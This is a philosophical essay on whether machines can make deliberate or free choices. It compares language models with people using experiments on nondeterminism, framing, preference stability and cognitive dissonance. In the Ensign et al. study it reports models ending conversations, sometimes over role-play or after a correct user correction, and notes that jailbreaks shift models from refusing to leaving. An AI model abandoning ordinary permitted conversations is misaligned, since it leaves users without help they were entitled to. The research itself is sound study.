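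Alfred Mele's zygote argument involves a single act of manipulation. A goddess, Diana, knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws. She assembles a zygote atom by atom so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will deliberate rationally and do something she wants done. If Ernie isn't free, and nothing important separates his zygote from any other in a deterministic universe, then nobody in such a universe is free. Mele doesn't commit himself to the premise that Ernie isn't free. It is easy to doubt, since Ernie could be exactly like a man whose zygote came about in the usual way. Engineering a person's origin also needn't make him a machine. Turing thought it was probably possible to rear a complete person from one skin cell, and said we would not be inclined to call this constructing a thinking machine.

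Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply another of Mele's ideas to robots. In Mele's example, Ann has made herself into a hard-working philosopher over many years. Beth has other interests until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The two women may now be psychologically alike, but Beth isn't autonomous with respect to her new values, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to form and revise values. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy, because engineers had installed its values.

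But Beth already had values, and could revise them, before the brainwashers bypassed both. An untrained network has no values and no capacity to revise them, and neither does a newborn child. Genes and upbringing give a child her first values before she can accept or refuse any of them. List therefore regards it as unrealistic to require control over everything that shaped one's personality and preferences, a requirement a court would never impose. Developers usually have more deliberate aims than parents and can test and retrain a model many times. But they have far less control than Diana, because they can't foresee everything the model will do.

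Delarivière's account is a better place to look for a difference. He thinks people gradually make their actions their own by evaluating what they did and revising how they act. If a person's reasoning came partly from an implanted device, he would count the device as separate from her as long as it could be removed. If we couldn't separate her from the device even in imagination, he would count the reasons as hers. A language model's training can't be separated from its reasoning in this way, so it isn't like a removable device. But a typical model's weights stay fixed after training, and it does much less to revise itself than a person does over twenty years.

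That is a difference in how machines are currently designed. Zambak notes that Sloman argued in 1978 that a program able to modify itself could acquire new desires, dislikes and principles as well as new facts. The origin of its first goals would still affect only whether it chose freely, not whether it chose at all, since Plum deliberates in all four of Pereboom's cases.

### Consciousness and the gap

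John Searle argued that people differ from machines in how they experience choosing. A woman may have good reasons to leave her job and still have to decide whether to leave. Once she has decided to, she still has to hand in her notice. If she decides to learn Russian, she has to keep making herself study. At each point, Searle says, she experiences a gap, because what came before doesn't seem enough to cause what comes next. She can't avoid this gap by becoming a determinist. A determinist diner who told the waiter he would wait and see what he ordered would in effect be choosing not to order.

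A simple chess program has no such gap. When it calculates that B is worth more than A, it plays B. A language model at temperature one has a gap of a sort between its probabilities and its output, but a random number selects the output.

Searle's gap could be either an experience or a real break in the chain of causes, and he didn't claim to have proved that it was more than an experience. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, whom Calì quotes at length, held that unconscious mechanisms produce both an action and the conscious thought that precedes it. In his view, people feel they willed the action because they interpret the thought as its cause. If he was right, a person could experience the gap even though her brain had already determined what she would do. A real break would require the physical process to be indeterministic, and consciousness doesn't guarantee that.

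In reply, List argues that free will and consciousness are separate concepts, whatever most people think of the connection. A "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that functions as a person does but feels nothing, could have goals, options and control over its actions. A being that only underwent experiences could be conscious without controlling anything. On this view, people are both conscious and free, but the meanings of the words don't require the two to go together.

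This works only if goals and beliefs don't require consciousness, and some philosophers think they do. List knows this and prefers definitions that assume as little as possible. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it doesn't show that those philosophers are wrong. If they are right, a machine without consciousness couldn't represent alternatives in the full sense, so it couldn't choose deliberately either. Even if they are wrong, consciousness could still be necessary for free choice, but someone would have to explain what it adds. The feeling of a gap doesn't seem to improve a comparison or give the chooser more control over the result.

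Nobody knows whether a machine could be conscious, so it is too early to say whether this difference between people and machines is one of principle or only a result of how machines are designed today.

### Living things that settle what happens

Helen Steward sees a deeper difference, in the power to act at all. In her view, an agent settles what happens. Before a woman raises her arm, it is open whether the arm will go up at that moment, and she settles the question by raising it. If determinism were true, the distant past would already have settled it, and there would be no agents. Steward believes there obviously are agents, so she rejects determinism. She counts many animals as agents, so she doesn't treat choice as unique to people.

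On Steward's view, an ordinary program settles nothing, and connecting it to a Geiger counter wouldn't help, because the counter would then settle the matter. She thinks an animal is different because it acts as a whole and directs its own parts. She emphasises that it can also refrain from acting. For example, whatever reasons a woman has for raising her arm, she need not raise it just then.

Calì raises refraining as a separate objection. If a machine receives an input and doesn't go on to its next state, an engineer says that it has crashed, while a person can refrain from acting without malfunctioning. But this compares the machine's internal states with the person's actions. An AI agent can consider sending an email and decide not to while its processor goes through its usual states, just as a person's brain goes on working while she keeps her arm down. Steward requires that both courses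 be open until the agent acts, and Calì's example doesn't show that people meet this requirement.

Her argument therefore distinguishes people from machines only if animals are indeterministic in the right way, which is still an open question in physics and biology. Even if they are, she would need to show why only a living body could settle things as a whole. Evolution may have produced the only systems that do so thus far, but engineers might still be able to build one.

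Kevin Farnsworth concentrates on self-maintenance. He argues that a free agent must have a self that does the choosing, more than one possible action, and an internal way of evaluating options by its own goal. List quotes his view that "present-day artificial robots" fail mainly because they aren't Kantian wholes, whose parts exist for and by means of one another. A cell's membrane, for example, holds in the chemicals that build and repair the membrane. A robot's arm doesn't help to make its motor, and a factory makes both. Farnsworth doesn't think consciousness is necessary for free will, and he suspects that quite simple organisms have it.

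It is not obvious why a chooser must maintain itself. A patient whose heart, lungs and kidneys have failed may depend on machines to stay alive but can still decide whether to continue treatment. Her cells still maintain themselves, but that doesn't seem to be what makes the decision hers. A chess program wouldn't compare moves any better if it ran on a robot that could rebuild its own circuits.

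The requirement makes more sense as an account of where goals come from. An organism needs food to survive, whereas a chess computer goes on existing whether it wins or loses. A critic can reply that natural selection gave organisms their goals just as training gives a network its goals. Delarivière describes selection as a process that evaluates creatures by letting them live and reproduce. Still, a hungry animal fares worse if it doesn't eat, whatever produced its hunger. Most machines have nothing at stake in this sense. Farnsworth's phrase "present-day" suggests that he thinks this depends on how machines are designed. Having something at stake bears more on whose choice something is than on whether anything compared the options.

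### Copies, rewinding and prediction

Engineers can save a program's state, copy it, and run the copy first to learn what the original will do. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether physics might prevent anyone from doing the same to a person.

Aaronson starts from the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, according to which no procedure can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The theorem would protect people from being copied only if such states affected what they do. He therefore supposes that some particles have carried quantum states undisturbed since the early universe, and that nobody could have known these states even as probabilities. He calls them freebits. If they can affect whether a neuron fires, and the brain magnifies the effect, then nobody could predict a person's choices by scanning her brain,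 however good the scanner.

He doesn't think ordinary quantum randomness is enough for freedom. We can't say when a Geiger counter will click, but we can calculate the probabilities exactly, and an event with known probabilities doesn't seem any freer than a throw of dice. He also considers an AI that gets its unpredictability from a gerbil in a box. The AI would work just as well with an ordinary random-number generator in place of the gerbil, so the unpredictability isn't really the AI's own. He suggests that a brain may have no clean boundary between the part that computes and the source of its unpredictability.

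Aaronson offers this as speculation, and brain research could refute it. Zambak thinks quantum events are far too small to influence the neural events behind decisions. He attributes human unpredictability to the brain's complexity instead.

Even if Aaronson is right about brains, we would still have to ask why a choice should be less free because someone could predict it. List dislikes alcoholic drinks and orders a soft drink whenever he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict this because they understand his reasons, and he is still choosing. It shouldn't matter if they predicted his order from a perfect copy of him in the next room, because he would still compare the drinks himself and control what he orders.

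A more serious consequence of rewinding is that anyone who can restart a language model can try different requests until it agrees. A salesman with this power could restore a customer to her earlier state whenever she refused, and try a different pitch. If she agreed on the fiftieth attempt, she would have no memory of the forty-nine refusals. She would have compared her options every time, but her agreement would be worth very little. Getting one answer from a language model by this method likewise shows little about what it would usually do, and the same would be true of people if anyone could rewind them.

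All digital machines can in principle be copied, but engineers could build a machine that depended on unknown quantum states, and the no-cloning theorem would rule out copying those too. Any difference here is between digital systems and certain physical ones. It doesn't affect deliberate choice, and it affects free choice only for those who think freedom requires the kind of unpredictability Aaronson describes.

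### Waiting for a prompt

A chatbot does nothing until someone types. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should regard automated cars and weapons as partners in collaborations that people "initiate, supervise, and manage", not as acting on their own. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (van Lier, 2023) extended this view to ChatGPT. Because a user has to find the right prompt, check the result and correct it, van Lier regarded the text as the work of a "collaborative agent" made up of the user and the model. In her view, the user does the understanding and has authority over the model.

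List replies that a system may have free will while it is active, and compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. In his view, initiative is a matter of degree and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

AI agents that work for many hours weaken the objection. Suppose a user asks the booking agent to arrange her trip to Leeds and goes to bed. By morning it has found that the trains are full, compared three buses, ruled out the cheapest because it arrives too late, and changed the hotel booking to suit one of the others. She gave one instruction and made none of these comparisons. Whether the agent acted unprompted after that instruction depends on what we count as the agent. A controlling program prompted the language model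 before each step, but that program is itself part of the whole agent.

Van Lier's description fits a conversation with a chatbot better than it fits this night's work. She herself discusses "self-driving laboratories", in which an AI system proposes hypotheses and has a robot test them. These laboratories don't need a researcher at each step, but they can run only the experiments their equipment allows. She leaves open whether to call this autonomy or high-level automation.

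Human choices often start with someone else's request too. A judge hears only the cases that people bring to her, and a waiter takes orders only when there are customers. But both have concerns of their own, and will find something to do if nobody asks anything of them. Engineers can easily set a language model to run every hour, but that wouldn't give it anything it wanted to do. A better imitation of people would need lasting goals from which it could generate its own tasks, as the Voyager agent does in Minecraft.

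Prompting is therefore a feature of particular designs, and it isn't evidence that a system can't select or choose deliberately once it has started. It matters mainly for responsibility, because Nyholm is still right that a person who starts a machine, watches it and can stop it is partly responsible for what it does.

### Choosing without being responsible

None of these arguments establishes that a machine could not make a free choice, and several do not count against its making deliberate choices. But even if a machine can choose, it does not follow that it can be blamed. List treats free will as a descriptive matter that helps to explain what a system does, and moral responsibility as a normative one. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that a machine could count as a moral agent without free will or mental states. On that view, the moral standing of machines would remain an open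 question even if they could not choose.

Delarivière argues that a machine would need more than choice to be held responsible, and he starts from what holding somebody responsible is for. We can deal with a dangerous creature by destroying it, locking it up, or rewarding and punishing it. With most adults we can also explain what was wrong and expect them to see the point, which he calls the responsibility strategy. This strategy suits only agents that can recognise a moral reason and use it to govern what they do next. Deep Blue could take the credit for its winning moves, but it couldn't appreciate praise or blame. If a software update stopped an android from committing murders, nobody would have held the android responsible by installing it.

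A language model is harder to classify. If a user explains that its advice hurt someone, it may acknowledge this and give different advice for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation without a record of the old one, it may give the original advice again, because the criticism did not change the model itself. A person who accepts criticism usually continues to act on it. Developers could reduce this difference by giving the model a lasting memory that affects how it acts.

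Responding to criticism may not be enough to make a machine deserve blame, though. Delarivière justifies blame by its effects, and blame can have good effects even when nobody deserves it. A manager who scolds an innocent employee might make the whole office more careful. If blame has to be deserved, and deserving it requires being able to feel guilt or suffer from other people's resentment, then a machine that felt nothing would be the wrong thing to blame, even if List is right that choice doesn't require consciousness.

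If a machine were responsible for its actions, that would not make anyone else less responsible. Delarivière gives the example of a friend who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald plans to shoot the president and hands him a gun. The friend is responsible for helping, which doesn't reduce Oswald's responsibility. By the same reasoning, a developer who deliberately trained a model to deceive customers would be no less to blame if the model had chosen to deceive them.

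## Experiments that repeat or change the input, on language models and on people

Arguments about ability and responsiveness to reasons depend on what a system would do if its situation were repeated or changed. Experimenters can measure this without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. They can repeat an input exactly, change details that shouldn't matter, change the reasons for and against an answer, or tell the subject that it is free to choose. They have tried all of these on both people and language models, but rarely with the same materials, so most comparisons are rough.

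### The same input again

Language models often produce different text from the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the text should always be the same. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace came next, as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, relied on the text being the same each time in treating language models as deterministic systems.

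The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few, which can change which of two tokens scores higher when their scores are almost equal.

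The order of the additions varies because the number of requests from other users varies. A server processes waiting requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, one core can do all the adding for one request. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the rounding. A user who sends the same prompt at noon and at midnight can therefore get different answers, even though nothing other users wrote has entered her prompt. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the chip's cores finish their work at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the explanation for language models, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

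The researchers rewrote the routines so that the order of addition was the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a batch of 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running language models, slowed by about 34% on average when its developers adopted the routines. Users of SGLang can also fix the seed for runs at temperatures above zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also change a model's responses. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different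 chain and sometimes a worse answer.

In the Feynman experiment, the prompt was the same each time, but the complete state of the system varied. We could count the other requests as further input or, as Thinking Machines Lab prefers, as a property of the system that varies from the user's point of view. Either way, the variation in the answers had nothing to do with Feynman. It disappeared when engineers changed how a chip adds numbers, so it would be strange to credit the model with freedom because of it.

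People's answers also vary when a question is repeated. Economists usually study this with gambles, because they can pay participants according to their choices. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked the same 100 questions on two occasions, each a choice between two options, and used the answers to compare theories of how people value risk. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, examined whether people reverse their choices because of what they have just seen. For example, a £3 prize may look generous after a run of £1 prizes but poor after £5 ones.

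In one experiment, participants chose between the same 50 pairs of gambles in four rounds, with one order for the first and third rounds and another for the second and fourth. The experimenters excluded 11 people who seemed not to be paying attention. The other 155 made the same choice in 80.7% of the comparisons between two rounds. (Hey found 89.8% agreement in 2001 with a larger set of similar gambles, but he compared only adjacent rounds.) Choices were no more consistent between rounds with the same order than between rounds with different orders. They were more consistent when the gambles differed more in expected value, and they became more consistent with practice. But practice didn't make people more likely to choose the gamble with the higher expected value. They increasingly followed simple rules of thumb, so their growing consistency was not a sign of better deliberation.

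People also reverse their choices on subjects more serious than small sums of money. In two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions recurred, with the patients swapped from left to right and their features reordered to make the questions harder to recognise. The table shows two of the recurring questions from the second study, which had 82 participants.

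| | Easy case: A | Easy case: B | Disputed case: A | Disputed case: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Hours of work possible afterwards | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | normal | overweight |
| Share of answers | 99.2% | 0.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% |

For each participant, the researchers calculated the share of her choices that went to the patient she chose more often. The average was 99.0% in the easy case and 85.8% in the disputed one. Someone who picks A 86% of the time, and whose answers are independent, will give the same answer on two random occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), which is slightly less consistent than the average gambler. Carelessness does not obviously explain this, because participants had to confirm every choice,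 went back to change fewer than 2% of them, and took longer over the disputed cases.

### Noise or a wish to vary

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, suspected that many people reverse their choices on purpose. They had participants choose between lotteries, repeating some questions three times at long intervals without warning. Later, they told participants that they would ask each question three times in a row. If reversals come from passing moods, or from mistakes in working out which lottery is better, people should give the same answer all three times, since little can change between answers. But 71% of participants varied their answers within a row, compared with 90% when the repetitions were far apart. Most of those who varied their answers in a row said in a questionnaire that they did so deliberately, typically to hedge. Only one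 randomly selected round would be paid, so someone who chose the safe lottery twice and the risky one once had in effect chosen a random mix of the two. Some participants also paid a small fee to let a simulated coin decide.

Participants knew that they had already answered the question, so this is not a clear case of people choosing differently in the same situation. A woman who takes the risky lottery because she has just taken the safe one twice is responding to a difference in her situation, and a deterministic program could easily follow the same policy.

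Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that noise in the brain's calculations explains most reversals. They use a standard model from economics, in which a person chooses *x* over *y* if

*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) + ε > 0,

where *u* is the value of an option to her and ε is an error that varies from one occasion to the next. If *x* is much better, only a large error can reverse the choice. If the two are nearly equal, a small one will. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that people varied on "hard" questions and almost never on easy ones, and that differences in value explained little beyond this. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the options in the hard questions had nearly equal values, while those in the easy ones were far apart, with nothing in between. The label "hard" therefore already contained most of the information about value. In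 new experiments that included many intermediate questions, differences in value predicted reversals well.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also let people randomise openly. The mixtures participants chose did not match how often they had picked each lottery over repeated questions. The two should have matched if the reversals were a roundabout way of randomising. When a coin toss cost money, participants used it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 out of 221 never did. This is strong evidence against deliberate randomising when questions are repeated at intervals. It is weaker evidence for the 71% who varied their answers to questions they knew to be identical, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise. The questionnaire doesn't settle the matter either, because people may invent a strategy afterwards to explain inconsistent answers.

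With one common assumption about the errors, the economists' model gives the probability of choosing *x* as

P(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))).

This is the softmax formula for a language model with two tokens at temperature one. If the values differ by 2, the better option is chosen with probability 0.88, and two independent choices agree 79% of the time. If they differ by 0.2, the probability is 0.55 and the choices agree about half the time. A person and a language model can therefore reverse their answers equally often and on the same kinds of question. The source of the variation isn't part of the formula. In the language model, it is a random number drawn after the network has computed the probabilities, whereas for the person ε stands for whatever the experimenter didn't measure, which might be random firing of neurons or a thought about last week's losses.

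Rounding at temperature zero is similar, since it can change the output only where two tokens are almost tied. Queens is part of New York City, so the model's two ways of continuing the sentence were about equally good. Someone who has told a story many times might vary the wording in the same way without having chosen anything. The kidney decisions are different because a person who changes her mind gives the kidney to somebody else.

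### Changes that should not matter

Repeating a question shows how consistent the answers are, but following a rigid rule can also produce perfectly consistent answers. There is better evidence that a person or model chooses for reasons when the answer stays the same after we change details that give no reason to choose differently.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had four possible answers, ordered by strength. The researchers reversed the order, so that a list that had begun with "Very important" now began with "Not at all important". They also varied whether the model had to give the number of its answer or write it out. All five models changed answers in response. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average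 shift was often larger than the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which was 0.114.

The figure of 0.114 in that comparison measures how much national populations differ. Khan and colleagues did not test how much one person's answers would change if the list were reversed. Other researchers have found order effects in people, including on questions where they might be expected to have settled views. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied 118 races in Ohio's 1992 elections, in which the order of names differed between precincts. The order affected the result in nearly half of the races, almost always in favour of the candidate listed first, who gained about two and a half percentage points on average. The effect was larger in races that voters knew little about, since voters with no reason to prefer either candidate still have to mark somebody and can pick the first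 name as well as any other.

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues had models judge cover letters from job applications. GPT-4o first rewrote each letter in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of six such contrasts. Models rated the letters differently when they compared two letters than when they scored each separately. Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its ratings on three of the six contrasts. Requiring it to give its reasons before the rating also changed its ratings on three contrasts, only one of which was also affected by the assigned role.

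Some of these changes could reasonably affect a rating. A person who has to explain her rating may notice something she would otherwise have missed, and it would be odd to hold that against her. A language model's written reasons become part of the text from which it computes the rating, so we should expect the rating to differ. A career coach might also reasonably look for different things in a letter than an employer would. Changing the order of the answers is a cleaner test because nobody could offer the order as a reason.

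People, too, judge options differently when they compare them than when they assess them separately. In a pattern economists call preference reversal, people choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the gamble they turned down.

The most famous experiment on changing a question's wording is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. The certain programme was chosen by 72%. A second group read the same problem described in deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain programme, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody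 would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme, although its outcome was the same.

Tversky and Kahneman had to give the two versions to different groups, because someone who had just answered one might have recognised the other. Their result therefore shows that many people would have answered differently if given the other version, but not which ones. An experimenter can give both versions to the same language model from the same starting point and see exactly which answers change. This makes inconsistencies easier to document in models than in people, so we should be cautious about concluding that models have more of them.

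Because answers can change with the order or wording of a question, an answer to a single version is poor evidence of a preference, whether it comes from a model or a person. But a model or person whose answers change this way may still respond to reasons in other cases. The voters who favored the first candidate listed in an obscure race, for example, may have had firm reasons for their choice of president.

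### Changing the reasons

Preference studies vary the outcomes that models choose between. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether the answers fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the preferred outcome has the higher one. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such function exists. If its choices are consistent, the function summarises them and predicts its choices between new pairs. They report that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and conclude that something like a value system is emerging.

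Coherent preferences alone are weak evidence that a system compares outcomes. A program that always preferred whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would be perfectly coherent and would have a utility function in the mathematical sense, but it would not respond to anything that makes one outcome better than another. The content of the preferences is therefore more interesting than their coherence, and what researchers find depends greatly on how they ask.

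Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between saving some number of lives in one country and some number in another. The exchange rates they calculated from these choices implied that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o had given these answers because it had no way to say that the lives were equal. They compared every pair of the 11 countries in both directions, once with a scale of four answers, which forced a preference, and once with a fifth answer, "No preference", added in the middle. The model again favoured some countries over others when it had four answers, but chose "No preference" for 100% of the pairs when it had five.

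Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking came largely from how the question was put. Some small influence may decide the forced answers because nothing else does, as when voters with no preference pick the first name on a ballot. But developers train models to say that all lives have equal value, so GPT-4o may instead select "No preference" because that is the acceptable answer, while the forced choice exposes a bias that could affect other decisions. One way to test between these explanations would be to offer 11 lives in one country against 10 in another. A system that valued the lives equally would prefer the 11, whichever country they were in. If GPT-4o still answered "No preference", that answer would look more like a way of declining the question.

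Porter changed the reasons more directly, by giving models moral dilemmas, then adding a personal relationship or social pressure. Porter counts a change of judgement as responsiveness to reasons, and the hypothesis would have failed if the model's decisions had stayed the same whatever was added. Porter concludes that language models have the functional capacities for compatibilist free will.

This test is too easy to pass, since even a thermostat acts differently when its situation differs. Fischer and Ravizza's account of reasons-responsiveness requires a pattern of recognised reasons that other people can understand, and some of Porter's additions aren't good reasons. If a model decides that the driver of a runaway tram should turn left, then changes its answer because a bystander insists, Porter's criterion counts the change in the model's favour, but most people would see it as weakness.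 In a more demanding version, researchers would state in advance which additions ought to change the judgement, and would count it against the model if any others did. Porter also describes models as experiencing cognitive dissonance, which the study defines as psychological discomfort at one's own inconsistency. A model's written admission that it has contradicted itself is evidence that it can detect the contradiction, but not that it is uncomfortable.

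### The option to leave

Asking a model to pick between two described outcomes shows only what it would say, but if the model can end the conversation, its output has an effect. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) calls ending the conversation "bailing" and compares three ways of offering it. The model could call a software tool that ended the conversation, write a particular string of words, or respond to a message, inserted by the researchers, that asked whether it wanted to continue.

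Ensign and colleagues took real conversations between users and ChatGPT from two public collections and had three smaller models respond to every user message, with the earlier part of the conversation as context. Depending on the model and method, the models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations. These figures might be too high for two reasons. The researchers estimated that 22% of the exits after an inserted question were false positives. They also found that a model may leave up to four times as often when the earlier replies come from a different model, which they could not fully explain. After correcting for both, they estimated that the models left 0.06% to 7% of the conversations.

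When models left conversations is more informative than how often they left. The researchers examined 8,319 cases in which a small Qwen model left. Many involved abusive users or harmful requests, but the model also left when users asked it to play a role or insisted that they themselves were the assistant. Sometimes it left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, writing that it had lost faith in its ability to give accurate information. Some topics were overrepresented by accident. For example, 728 of the conversations were about fish dying from farts, probably all from the same user.

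To compare more models, Ensign and colleagues wrote BailBench, a set of single messages with ten in each of 163 categories. They ran every message ten times per method. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models whose weights are public. Rates varied considerably with the wording of the offer to leave. When the researchers asked outright whether the model wanted to leave, the rate also depended on whether "continue" or "leave" came first, just as the order of candidates on a ballot affects how people vote.

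So the same irrelevant influences that affect a model's answers to other questions also affect whether it leaves a conversation. But they don't fully explain when it leaves, since a model that left at random would not leave mainly over abuse and harmful requests. A simple explanation for this pattern could be that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and leaving is another way of refusing.

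Ensign and colleagues compared how often models refused requests with how often they left conversations. Across many models, the refusal rate on BailBench did not predict the exit rate. In two Qwen models, jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, tended to reduce refusals and increase exits. In up to 34% of cases, a jailbroken model left when it had the option but would otherwise have complied with the request, compared with 2% or less without the jailbreak.

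The exact size of this gap is uncertain because for two of the three methods the researchers couldn't observe both responses at once. A model that calls the exit tool often writes nothing else, so there is no answer to check for a refusal. To estimate how often a model left without refusing, they measured how often it refused each message when it had no exit, then multiplied the probability of not refusing by the probability of leaving. This can overstate the rate. If a model refuses a message in half of its runs and leaves in exactly those runs, it never leaves without being disposed to refuse, but the calculation gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The finding that jailbreaks move the two rates in opposite directions doesn't depend on this calculation and is better evidence that leaving and refusing are distinct.

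When a chatbot ends a conversation, the cause can also lie outside the model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot used to end conversations, sometimes because a separate program had classified them as unsuitable and sometimes because its instructions told it to stop when there was tension with the user. Users would have seen much the same thing in both cases. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations, with instructions to use it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user, and never if someone might be at risk of suicide. A model that rarely ends conversations under such instructions may do so more often without them, so the rate reflects the instructions as well as the model's own dispositions.

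Ensign and colleagues argue that it is uncertain whether models have moral standing, and that information about when they leave conversations would matter if they did. They don't claim to have shown that models have interests. Their results show that whether a model leaves depends partly on the content of the conversation, but not whether the model represented staying and leaving as alternatives and compared them.

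### Telling the subject that it is free to choose

Social psychologists have long believed that people react differently to their own actions when they think they chose them. In a typical experiment, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Some are told to write it, while others are told that the decision is entirely theirs, although the experimenter would be grateful for an essay on that side. Afterwards, the students' opinions are supposed to move toward what they wrote, especially if they felt free to refuse. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, students who had no choice can explain the essay by the instruction, while those who think they chose feel a conflict between their opinion and their act, and reduce it by changing their opinion.

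In *Kernels of Selfhood* (PNAS, 2025), Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then give its own assessment of him. In two preregistered studies, its assessment moved in the direction of the essay, and moved much more when the prompt had given the model an apparent choice of which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues describe this as a functional analogue of human selfhood and say the mechanism is still unknown.

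At least the first result has a simpler explanation. When the model assesses Putin, its essay is part of the text from which it computes the answer. Language models tend to continue in the direction of the preceding text, so an admiring essay makes an admiring assessment more probable. GPT-4o's shift lasts only as long as the essay stays in its context, whereas the student answers without her essay in front of her, and any change in her opinion might last until the next day.

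The larger shift after an apparent choice is harder to explain. The words that offer the choice are part of the text, and they could affect the assessment in several ways. They might lead the model to write a more enthusiastic essay, which would then have more influence. Experimenters could check for this by swapping the essays, so that the model assesses Putin after being offered a choice but with an essay written without that offer in its context. Or the model may have learned from its training text that people who freely choose to praise something tend to mean it. It could apply this sensible inference to the author of the text in its context without having a self or feeling any conflict.

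The human effect that GPT-4o appeared to reproduce is in doubt. In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a replication with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who were told they were free to choose, and who wrote against their own opinion, became more favourable to the position than students who wrote about something neutral. But they did not differ significantly from students who were told they had to write the essay. On this point, GPT-4o's results were closer to the textbook account than people's were, as one should expect of a system trained on a great deal of writing about people, including summaries of famous experiments. Students may also doubt an experimenter who tells them they are free to refuse. In either case, the experiment measures how the subject responds to a statement about its freedom, and that response could be the same whether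 or not the statement is true.

### A model trained on human choices

A language model that reproduces people's choices, including their inconsistencies, might choose in the same way people do. The strongest candidate is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychological experiments. The records contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, remembering and learning which option pays best. Training adjusted the model to give a higher probability to each choice a person had made.

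The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose records were not in its training data. In almost every experiment, it predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with flying carpets, and on some tasks unlike those in its training. Its internal activity also became more useful for predicting recordings of human brain activity. A program that had only memorised particular people's answers could not have done this.

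Jeffrey Bowers and other critics replied that a model can predict people's choices well on the usual tasks and still work very differently from people, and they looked for conditions that would reveal the difference. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could recall up to 256. It could also produce "reaction times" of one millisecond, too fast for any human nervous system. These failures are informative because psychologists explain much of human choice by limits on memory and speed. If Centaur makes a human-like mistake in a task where people forget, it cannot be because it forgot as they do.

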